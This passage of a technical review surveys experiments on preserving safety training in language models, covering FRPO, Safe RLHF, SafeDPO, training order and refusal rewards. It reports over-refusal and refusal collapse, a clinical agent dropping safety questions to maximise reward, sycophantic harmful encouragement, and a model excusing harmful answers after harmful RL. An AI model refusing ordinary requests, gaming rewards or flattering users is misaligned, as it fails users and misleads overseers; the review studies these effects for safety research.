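| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

On average, 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training, but almost none of the helpfulness gain survived safety training.

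Each second stage used the model from the first stage as its reference, which should help preserve the earlier training. Plaut argues that this can't explain the persistence, because the first stage had the same kind of constraint and still changed the models far more. It also can't explain why safety lasted and helpfulness didn't.

A simpler explanation for the difference may be that the safety pairs had a stronger effect than the helpfulness pairs, whichever came first. According to the theory of training in stages, both orders should produce the same model if the reference is updated, and its behaviour should depend on which set of preferences is stronger. If the models also lie on one line between safe and helpful, the two persistence values should add up to 1. The averages add up to 0.95 at $\beta=0.05$ and 0.88 at $\beta=0.1$, with individual models ranging from 0.68 to 1.16. Plaut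 didn't repeat the second stage with the original model as the reference, which would have tested the theory directly.

Across all the training configurations, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness, roughly along a line ($R^2=0.77$). Training on safety and helpfulness together only moved the models to another point on that line. The training data contained better strategies, such as looking up missing information before acting, and GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures. The combined dataset had far fewer usable pairs, so joint training might have done better with more data.

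Plaut doesn't rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much. The original models scored between about 2.2 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had limited room to improve. The experiment also covers only DPO, one benchmark and fairly small models.

These results are compatible with the findings about chat models. Safety in ToolEmu mostly means acting carefully on a legitimate request, and refusing can be unsafe, such as when the task is to send firefighters to a fire. A careful agent can still be helpful, whereas a chat model can't both refuse the PIN request and write the message. Plaut also removed safety from the helpfulness criteria. Safety and helpfulness scores then had almost no correlation in the training data ($R^2=0.01$), so the helpfulness pairs didn't consistently favour reckless behaviour.

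### Rewards for efficiency and user satisfaction

Careful behaviour can disappear quickly when the later reward opposes it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) first used SFT to teach an agent a safe procedure for handling prescription refill requests. RL then raised the total reward but cut the average number of questions the agent asked per case from 2.8 to 1.3, because asking fewer was the easiest way to score well. By an early checkpoint, the agent's score on high-risk cases had fallen from 0.195 to −0.007.

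Some of the questions the agent no longer asked had been unnecessary, because after SFT it had investigated harmless cases too much. Dropping them improved its results on ordinary cases, and this gain hid the loss on dangerous cases in the overall score. A developer checking whether safety survived should therefore report high-risk cases separately.

A similar problem arises when the reward is user satisfaction. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 chat models with GRPO, using another model to predict user satisfaction. Half of the simulated users wanted approval for a bad decision or agreement with their political views, and the other half gave feedback favouring sound advice or balanced answers. Llama 3.1 8B replied "Go for it!" when an aspiring fashion model asked about smoking to stay thin.

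A model could earn the reward without giving harmful advice, by pleasing users through its tone or by tailoring its answer to them. When playing a life coach, larger models gave less harmful encouragement than smaller ones (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). But when acting as a general assistant giving advice about harmful actions, larger models gave more (0.81). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details of the setting, including the model's role. Most standard safety benchmarks, including one for jailbreaks, didn't predict which models would become harmful.

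They also found that on-policy RL gave the models some protection, since harmful behaviour that a model rarely produces is rarely there to reward.

### Safety training designed to survive later updates

All these experiments leave the earlier safety stage as it is. FRPO, the method in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, changes it by looking for a model that would keep a high reward even after the worst change within a set KL divergence:

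$$\max_\theta\;\min_{Q:\;\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta]\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is any model that later training might produce, and $\rho$ limits how far $Q$ can move on average over the safety prompts. The objective also includes the usual KL penalty towards the earlier reference model.

FRPO doesn't have to simulate the later training. The worst change within the limit shifts probability towards the responses with the lowest rewards, and the researchers used this to turn the inner problem into a formula. For each prompt, FRPO maximises

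$$-\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to the worst responses. As $\lambda$ grows, the objective approaches ordinary average reward.

Suppose one model gets a reward of 1 on 95% of its responses to the PIN request and 0 on the other 5%, while a second always gets 0.85. The first has the higher average, 0.95, so it would score higher under ordinary RL. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the FRPO score is about 0.58 for the first and 0.85 for the second. The first model already writes the scam message occasionally, and later training could make those responses more common.

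The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, once with FRPO and once with GRPO. They kept the two versions at similar KL divergences from the original model, and both were about equally safe after this training. They then trained both versions further in three different ways, with three runs of each.

After SFT on Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, than the GRPO models and several other safety-trained models did. On StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers are, they matched the best of those other safety-trained models.

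SFT on GSM8K reduced safety more sharply in the Mistral models than in the Qwen ones. FRPO slowed the loss in both families, and its advantage over GRPO was larger for Mistral. After SFT, Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K if it had been trained with FRPO and 55.5% if it had been trained with GRPO, so FRPO's advantage didn't come simply from learning less maths. But a Llama 3 model whose developers had suppressed its internal representations of harmful content kept its refusals better after SFT on GSM8K than the Qwen model trained with FRPO.

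Safety was harder to preserve during RL for helpfulness, which used GRPO on 15,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions that often call for long answers. Every model became less safe, partly because longer answers to harmful requests contained more harmful detail. Models trained with a smaller $\lambda$ stayed safer but gained slightly less helpfulness, so developers using FRPO still had to choose how to trade one against the other.

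FRPO also helped preserve a skill unrelated to safety, which supports the explanation of why it works. After RL on maths and then SFT on code, accuracy on a maths test fell from 73.0% to 42.3% with GRPO but only to 64.5% with FRPO at its best setting. The method can't protect against every update, because its guarantee only covers changes up to a chosen size, and deliberate training on harmful answers can change the model by more than that.

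### Rewards for harmful answers

When RL rewards harmful answers, earlier training seems to delay the loss of refusal rather than prevent it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught the open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against causing harm. They then used RL to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, while penalising harmful answers to the same requests in ordinary wording.

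Without the constitution training, the share of harmful answers to new maths-style requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With it, the share reached 60% in that time, but by 120 steps it was nearly as high as without the training. Continuing to reward the constitution-trained models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, to 65% after 120 steps.

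The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule resisted for about as long. The extra training may have slowed the change for some more general reason. More encouragingly, Khursheed and colleagues cite a study in which models trained with RL towards beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than models given the same amount of other training.

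Some effects of the constitution outlasted the harmful RL. In a separate test of honesty, lying barely increased after RL in the models trained on the constitution, but it increased more in the original gpt-oss-20b after the same RL. The original model also kept refusing nearly all harmful requests in ordinary wording, so a test that used only such requests would have missed most of the damage.

In 92% of the harmful answers from the models trained on the constitution, the reasoning included an excuse for why the rules didn't apply, such as a shiv being "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for the original model after the same RL. Adding the constitution to the prompt didn't bring the rate of harmful answers back to near its earlier level.

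## Experiments on training safety and helpfulness in sequence or together

A developer who expects helpfulness training to erode refusals can put the safety stage last, or train for both aims at once. Developers have combined the two aims in four main ways:

- mixed batches, where the PIN request and its refusal appear alongside ordinary requests in the same SFT or DPO run
- one preference model, which learns from people's comparisons of both helpfulness and harmlessness and supplies a single reward for RL
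- a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, which RL then weighs against each other
- separate stages for safety and helpfulness, in either order

### One preference model for both aims

Anthropic used a single preference model early on. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked to language models and compared two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful response, which was treated as the worse one in training.

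To test how much helpfulness and harmlessness data conflict, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, in mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Models trained on only one kind scored far below 50% on the other, which is worse than guessing. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons learns to prefer fuller answers, so it will tend to rank a scam message above a refusal to write one.

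Training preference models on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data resolved the conflict between the two aims, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Giving the harmlessness loss ten times the weight cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they can apply a different standard to each. Adding comparisons of text summaries to the mix harmed neither helpfulness nor harmlessness, so training a preference model on two tasks doesn't always create a conflict.

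Even with a preference model that handled both aims, RL didn't always produce a balanced assistant. Early in the project, many of the models trained with RL gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. As with refusal collapse, a stock reply was the easiest way to score well. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range found in the comparison data, but their helpfulness scores hadn't.

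Having workers pick the more harmful response made this worse, because the data then showed what to avoid but very little of what a thoughtful refusal looks like. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by raising the share of helpfulness prompts in RL. The final models were very helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for helpfulness alone. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic instead trained assistants in stages, first purely to be helpful and then to be harmless as well.

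### A separate limit on harm

With one preference model, the balance between helpfulness and safety depends on the data mixture, and the developer can't set it directly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two aims from the start. Annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They could rank a scam message as more helpful than a refusal, and the refusal as less harmful, without deciding which mattered more. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

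Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $c$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels fix the zero point of the cost, so a harmful response should score above zero and a harmless one below. RL then solves

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le b$$

with the usual KL penalty, where $b$ is the limit on average cost. In practice, the model trains on the combined reward $r-\lambda c$. The weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training:

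$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar c_k-b)$$

Here $\bar c_k$ is a running average of the cost and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. In their third round of training, Dai and colleagues used $b=-3$ and $\alpha=0.04$, and started $\lambda$ at 1. If the average cost is −1, the responses are harmless on average, but the cost exceeds the limit by 2, so $\ln\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.08 and $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.08. If the cost stayed at −1, $\lambda$ would reach about 4 after ten updates, because the adjustment grows with $\lambda$. If the average cost were −5, the first update would lower $\lambda$ to 0.92 and shift the balance back towards helpfulness.

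Dai and colleagues applied this three times to Alpaca-7B, collecting new comparisons in each round and adding prompts from deliberate attacks in the second and third. The share of responses that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and both the annotators and GPT-4 judged the final model more helpful than the original. The new data in each round contributed to these gains, so the gains don't measure the effect of the changing weight alone.

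Two comparisons from the first round are more informative. Conventional training on one overall preference, using the same responses, made the model more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues also trained with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training neglected safety at low weights and helpfulness at high ones, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF's adjustable weight.

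In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final value of $\lambda$ would lead to the same optimum. So the adjustable weight must do better either because it finds a value that Dai and colleagues didn't test, or because it changes during a run that never reaches the optimum. Either would be useful to a developer who can't afford to train seven models.

A limit on the average cost still lets some harmful responses through. For example, nine refusals with a cost of −5 each and one scam message with a cost of 8 average −3.7, which satisfies a limit of −3. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) cites HC-RLHF as an example of later work that tightens the constraint, replacing the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

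### Building the limit into preference pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, started from the stricter requirement that the model never give an unsafe response. In effect, this sets the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. The exact solution of the RL objective becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

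so the ideal model chooses among safe responses by helpfulness and gives the others no probability at all.

SafeDPO aims to make a model both helpful and safe in a single DPO stage, with no reward model, cost model or sampling. It needs pairs ranked for helpfulness and a safety label for each response. It keeps a pair as it is if the preferred response is safe, swaps the ranking if only the other is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. For example, an annotator may well have marked a scam message as more helpful than a refusal. After the swap, training on that pair teaches the model to refuse.

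The loss for each pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w-d_l)-(u_l-u_w)\,\Delta\big)$$

where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the same log ratios as in ordinary DPO, and $u$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. When a pair contains one safe and one unsafe response, the margin $\Delta$ forces training to push them further apart before the loss becomes small. When both are safe, the margin disappears. Kim and colleagues proved that the margin doesn't change the ideal model, and in their experiments the models were already very safe with $\Delta$ at zero. A margin of 50 made them less helpful.

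They trained a version of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. On the test prompts, a cost model rated about 97% of the responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated 100% of them harmless. The table shows their XSTest results, as judged by GPT-5.1.

| Training | Over-refusal | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs that prefer an unsafe response | 0.4% | 26.5% |
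| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| Stepwise alignment (Wachi and colleagues) | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing the pairs that favoured unsafe responses helped little, so most of the improvement must come from swapping pairs and training the model against the unsafe response. But SafeDPO refused about four times as many safe prompts as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint, which pushes the model to be cautious whenever a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one.

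The table also allows a rough comparison of joint and sequential training. Safe RLHF trains for safety and helpfulness together and stepwise alignment trains for them in stages, yet their results are within two percentage points of each other on both measures, as the theory predicts for two methods that solve the same constrained problem. However, Kim and colleagues used published checkpoints for stepwise alignment, so the two models didn't have the same starting point.

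Automated judges may make these methods look more helpful than they are. In a human evaluation on 100 test questions, SafeDPO and Safe RLHF scored almost the same, at 0.943 and 0.932 for safety and 0.499 and 0.497 for helpfulness. The model they both started from scored only 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness. GPT-4, however, had rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all, perhaps because GPT-4 gives safe answers credit for helpfulness.

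### Two DPO stages in both orders

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested how much of one preference a model retains after DPO on another. For each of four datasets, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on two objectives in sequence, in both orders. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and for PKU-SafeRLHF, instruction following and honesty for UltraFeedback, and verbosity and coherence for HelpSteer2. Each DPO stage used the model from the previous stage as its reference.

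They measured the outcome on pairs held out from training. The margin of a pair is again $\beta(d_w-d_l)$, now with the original model as the reference. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. By definition, the original model has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%. The table tracks results for the objective trained first.

| Dataset and order | Measured objective | After first stage | After second stage |
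|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | Harmlessness | 0.93 (67.0%) | 0.71 (61.4%) |
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | Helpfulness | 0.73 (66.1%) | 0.23 (55.4%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | Harmlessness | 14.07 (95.6%) | 16.93 (95.9%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | Helpfulness | 0.62 (67.3%) | 1.23 (57.4%) |
| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | Instructions | 8.20 (85.1%) | 15.11 (87.8%) |

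On HH-RLHF, training on harmlessness alone lowered helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. Bai and colleagues had already found that preference models trained on one objective scored below chance on the other. When the model was trained on the two objectives in sequence, the second stage reversed part of the gain from the first, but accuracy on both stayed above 50%.

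On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training increased the harmlessness margin from 14.1 to 16.9. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the safety data, in which many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. But the two objectives also seem to have overlapped. Training on helpfulness alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%, and Bhandari and colleagues note that most of the preferred responses in the helpfulness data were benign. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model stays safe after helpfulness training that rewards compliance with harmful requests.

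With the order reversed on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training, but helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. This can happen because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses in the average margin, whereas accuracy counts every pair equally. For example, if seven of ten pairs have a margin of 1 and three have −0.3, the average is 0.61 and the accuracy is 70%. If later training leaves six pairs at 2.5 and four at −0.7, the average rises to 1.22 while accuracy falls to 60%. A developer who tracked only the margin would have missed that the model was getting more pairs wrong.

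The second stage of training also affected some pairs more than others. When a model was trained on HH-RLHF for helpfulness and then for harmlessness, the helpfulness pairs it had ranked most confidently lost the most. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness pairs it had ranked most confidently gained the most from later helpfulness training.

Accuracy on the first objective sometimes fell a lot during the second stage, but the order of training had little effect on the final model. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness accuracy ended at 61.4% when harmlessness came first and 59.7% when it came second, and helpfulness accuracy ended at 57.8% and 55.4%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the final accuracies differed by less than two points. The theory of training in stages predicts this. How much a model "forgets" in a second stage may therefore reflect the relative strength of the two datasets more than their order.

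Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the objectives pushed the weights in opposite directions during the second stage, using a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. The average scores were between −0.007 and 0.028 on every dataset, even on HH-RLHF, where the objectives clearly interfered. Direct opposition therefore doesn't seem to explain the forgetting. The measurement covered only the LoRA weights and one fixed batch of examples, so it can't rule out conflict elsewhere.

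Bhandari and colleagues did not have the models write responses during testing, so there is no rate of unsafe responses. They also did not train a model on both objectives together. Both omissions matter for choosing a training recipe.

### Task order in supervised fine-tuning

Training order has had larger effects in SFT. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on pairs of tasks, one safety and one general, in both orders. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements (ToxiGenQA), answering questions without relying on stereotypes (BBQ), and responding gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). The general tasks were school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions.

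In all nine combinations, training on the safety task and then the general task reduced safety accuracy more than the reverse order reduced general accuracy, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 percentage points. In the worst case, accuracy on BBQ fell from 98% to 51% after training on common-sense questions. Losses also varied by social group, and on ToxiGenQA accuracy dropped most for statements about Muslims, whichever general task followed.

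These averages exaggerate how fragile safety training is compared with other training. The models scored between 91% and 98% on the safety tasks before the second stage, so they could lose many points. On the harder set of common-sense questions, which have yes-or-no answers, they started at only 61%, about 11 points better than guessing. Training on ToxiGenQA removed 9 of those points, most of what the model had learned.

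The model also has to choose from fixed answers in ToxiGenQA and BBQ, so some of the loss could come from a change in answer format. Scores on SaFeRDialogues, where the model writes its own reply, fell by 0.8 to 4.4 points. None of the tasks measured refusals.

Ung and colleagues explain the differences with an approximation for how much the loss on the first task, $L_A$, rises during the second:

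$$L_A(\theta_{AB})-L_A(\theta_A)\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

$\theta_A$ and $\theta_{AB}$ are the weights after the first and second tasks, $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between them, and $H$ measures how sharply the first task's loss curves around $\theta_A$. Where it curves sharply, even a small change in the weights raises that loss a lot. ToxiGenQA and BBQ had much sharper curvature than the general tasks, while SaFeRDialogues, where performance fell little, did not. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, though there were only six tasks.

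Raising the learning rate in the second stage, which increases $\Delta\theta$, did cause more forgetting of safety. Raising the learning rate in the first stage had no consistent effect, reducing forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increasing it for ToxiGenQA. A short third stage with 5% of the original safety data restored nearly all of the lost performance.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that putting safety first can also harm general ability. They wanted to compare what happens inside a model when it declines a question it can't answer and when it declines a request it shouldn't answer, so they needed models that do both. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on knowledge data and then safety data, in the reverse order, and on both datasets shuffled together. The figures in the table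 are averages across the three models. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | Refusals on AdvBench | Over-refusal on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 67.7% | 58.6% | 30.3% | 48.2% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 67.3% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 21.9% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 56.1% | 47.0% | 93.9% | 74.9% |
| Both together | 60.7% | 53.4% | 65.7% | 24.7% |

The safety-first models refused harmful requests most often, but they also refused three quarters of the safe prompts and did worse at general knowledge and maths. Part of the over-refusal came from the knowledge stage, which on its own raised the rate to 61%. The safety data included answers to harmless requests that look harmful, so training on it last corrected much of this over-refusal.

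This doesn't explain the whole loss of ability, because the safety-first models scored lower on MMLU than models trained on either dataset alone. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general when more refusal training follows. Their result points to a risk in training on two kinds of refusal data in sequence, but it may not apply when the second stage teaches a model to be helpful. The results also call for caution because the original Llama model, oddly, refused every unsafe prompt in XSTest but only 21% of those in AdvBench.

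### When order matters and when mixing helps

Order seems to matter less when a penalty keeps the second-stage model close to the first-stage model. In the DPO experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, each stage used the previous model as its reference, and both orders led to similar models. The SFT experiments had no reference model, and order changed the results substantially. The data also differed, so the missing reference model isn't the only possible explanation. Testing both orders with SFT and with DPO on the same prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

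Mixing helps most when the two datasets teach opposite behavior and nothing else keeps the model from forgetting the first. It let Bai and colleagues' preference models learn both objectives, and Fernando and colleagues found that alternating between objectives beat training on them in sequence. Son and colleagues' mixed models, however, did better than the safety-first ones on general ability and over-refusal but worse than the knowledge-first ones. For a developer who can't test both orders, mixing looks like the safer choice, as long as someone checks the balance between the objectives. In Bai and colleagues' early RL runs, the easier objective dominated even though the preference model had learned both.

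Most of these comparisons also don't separate the type of objective from the strength of its training signal. In PKU-SafeRLHF, each objective had up to 9,000 pairs, but the first stage produced a margin of 14 for harmlessness and only 0.6 for helpfulness. Any objective with such a large margin might survive later training, whether or not it concerned safety. The same problem affects Plaut's finding that safety outlasted helpfulness in both orders. Using equal numbers of examples doesn't solve it. A better test would first train on each objective alone until both produced the same gain in accuracy, then compare the two orders with a mixed run of the same total length.

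## Experiments on the share of harmful prompts in reinforcement learning

Developers who train for safety and helpfulness together in RL have to decide what share of the prompts should be harmful. A developer might describe the same run as both "5% safety data" and "80% harmful", because the two percentages are of different totals.

The share of safety prompts among all RL prompts determines how much of the run concerns safety. Safety prompts usually include harmless requests that look risky, so the share of safety prompts that are harmful determines how strongly that part of the run favours refusing. If 5% of all prompts are safety prompts and 80% of those are harmful, 4% of all prompts are harmful. If 40% are safety prompts and 10% of those are harmful, the total is also 4%. But in the second run, harmless requests outnumber harmful ones nine to one among the safety prompts, so the model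 would probably refuse much less.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 prompts, of which 40% were harmful, 30% borderline and 30% general instructions. If the borderline prompts count as safety data, 70% of the prompts were safety prompts, and 57% of those were harmful.

### Why refusing everything can earn the most reward

Suppose the reward is 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be the share of harmful prompts. A model that always refuses earns $q$ on average. A selective model that helps with a fraction $u$ of the harmful requests and refuses a fraction $o$ of the harmless ones earns $q(1-u)+(1-q)(1-o)$. Always refusing earns more when

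$$\frac{q}{1-q} \;>\; \frac{1-o}{u}$$

If every prompt is harmful, a selective model with $u$ at 10% and $o$ at 5% gets an average reward of 0.90, while a model that always refuses gets 1. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the selective model gets 0.925 and the model that always refuses gets 0.50. Their average rewards are equal at 9.5 harmful prompts for each harmless one, so even a small share of harmless prompts is enough to favor the selective model.

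The break-even point is lower for a less safe model, falling to 4.75 to one when $u$ is 20%. For comparison, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a ratio of five harmful prompts to one harmless prompt for its safety RL.

Kim and colleagues added harmless prompts with their own reward to TARS to avoid refusal collapse, and several later recipes do the same. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes harmful and harmless prompts for this reason, and *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a separate reward model on harmless prompts to discourage refusals.

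A developer can also discourage refusals without adding harmless prompts, by lowering the reward for refusing. Suppose a refusal of the PIN request earns 0.7, the scam message earns 0, and a safe reply about how banks really contact their customers earns 1. A model that attempts the safe reply but gives harmful help 10% of the time averages 0.9, which is more than it would earn by refusing. If it gives harmful help 40% of the time, it averages 0.6 and would do better to refuse. A refusal penalty therefore helps only when the model can reliably write safe answers that aren't refusals.

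### Training on harmful prompts alone

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) tested both kinds of reward on a training set with no harmless prompts. The model was Qwen3-4B, which can answer directly or think first. The prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and kept only prompts that produced both safe and unsafe responses, because the safety-only reward would have scored all eight responses to any other prompt the same. This left 13,700 training samples for the thinking mode and 6,700 for the direct mode.

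The safety-only reward used Qwen3Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. For a prompt $x$, thinking $t$ and answer $y$, it was

$$r(x,t,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if both } t \text{ and } y \text{ are safe}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The hybrid reward added a score $h(x,y)$ from a second model that rates helpfulness:

$$r(x,t,y)=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h(x,y)) & \text{if } t \text{ or } y \text{ is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h(x,y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is a refusal}\\ h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

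The reward penalises every refusal, even of a harmful request, but penalises harmful help more. The table gives the results in per cent. Two judge models that were not used in the reward, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B, rated safety. AIME25 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and Arena-Hard measures the win rate on difficult open-ended requests.

| Mode and reward | Refusals | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard |
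|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before RL | 12.9 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 9.5 |
| Direct, safety only | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 8.5 |
| Direct, hybrid | 5.3 | 98.1 | 86.5 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 10.7 |
| Thinking, before RL | 6.5 | 59.0 | 43.8 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 13.7 |
| Thinking, safety only | 95.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 11.7 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 6.2 | 97.4 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 16.6 |

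With the safety-only reward, the model refused almost everything. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and the technical report doesn't specify whether the refusal rate covers all of them. If it does, the direct mode must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, because harmful prompts made up only 90.5% of the test set.

The maths and coding scores did not reveal this collapse. In both modes, the collapsed model did slightly better on AIME25 than either the original or the hybrid model, and its coding scores fell by less than two points. Arena-Hard fell by one or two points, which a developer could easily have dismissed as noise. These benchmarks contain few requests that look harmful, so a model can refuse nearly every such request and still score well.

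The hybrid reward prevented the collapse even though training included no harmless prompts, but the model's safety ratings varied by judge. WildGuard rated over 97% of responses safe in both modes, while Qwen3-235B rated about one in seven unsafe in the direct mode and one in six in the thinking mode.

The size of the penalties may explain some of this. Suppose a safe answer has a helpfulness score of 2. If an attempted answer has probability $u$ of being harmful, its average reward is at most $2(1-u)-10u$, while the reward for refusing is at most −5. When both are at these limits, attempting an answer has a higher average reward than refusing as long as $u$ is below 58%. A reward like this can push a model to attempt an answer even when the answer would often be harmful. A smaller refusal penalty or a larger penalty for harm would lower that threshold, but the researchers didn't test other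 values. They also introduced the helpfulness score and the refusal penalty together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Varying both shares

OpenAI had already varied both shares in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Its reward combines a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $R_{\text{help}}$, with a weighted sum of features:

$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

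Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a grader model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user". The researchers wrote rules requiring the model to briefly refuse requests for criminal advice, respond with empathy to users who talk about harming themselves, and comply with harmless requests. They then generated responses of known quality and chose the weights $w_i$ so that the total reward ranked the best ones highest.

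By human labels, the safety prompts for RL comprised 2,679 to refuse, 2,679 to comply with and 513 that needed an empathetic response. Starting from this mixture, the researchers changed one factor at a time:

- Showing the model more of the safety prompts made it safer and slightly increased over-refusal. The style of its refusals improved most.
- Changing the ratio of prompts to refuse to prompts to comply with produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal.
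- Raising the number of self-harm prompts from about a quarter of the number of harmless ones to about the same number improved the empathetic responses without making the other safety measures worse.

The improvement in self-harm responses suggests that the overall share of harmful prompts doesn't describe a training set in enough detail. A training set may contain many harmful prompts but too few that train a particular kind of response.

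The researchers also ran the training with parts removed. The table shows the mid-sized model's results on OpenAI's internal test prompts. It follows the paper's text because the appendix with the raw figures appears to swap the safety and over-refusal headings for these runs.

| Training | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Safety examples in SFT, helpfulness reward in RL | 10.8% | 4.4% |
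| Rule-based reward in RL, no safety examples in SFT | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| Both | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Both, without the helpfulness reward on safety prompts | 5.9% | 8.7% |
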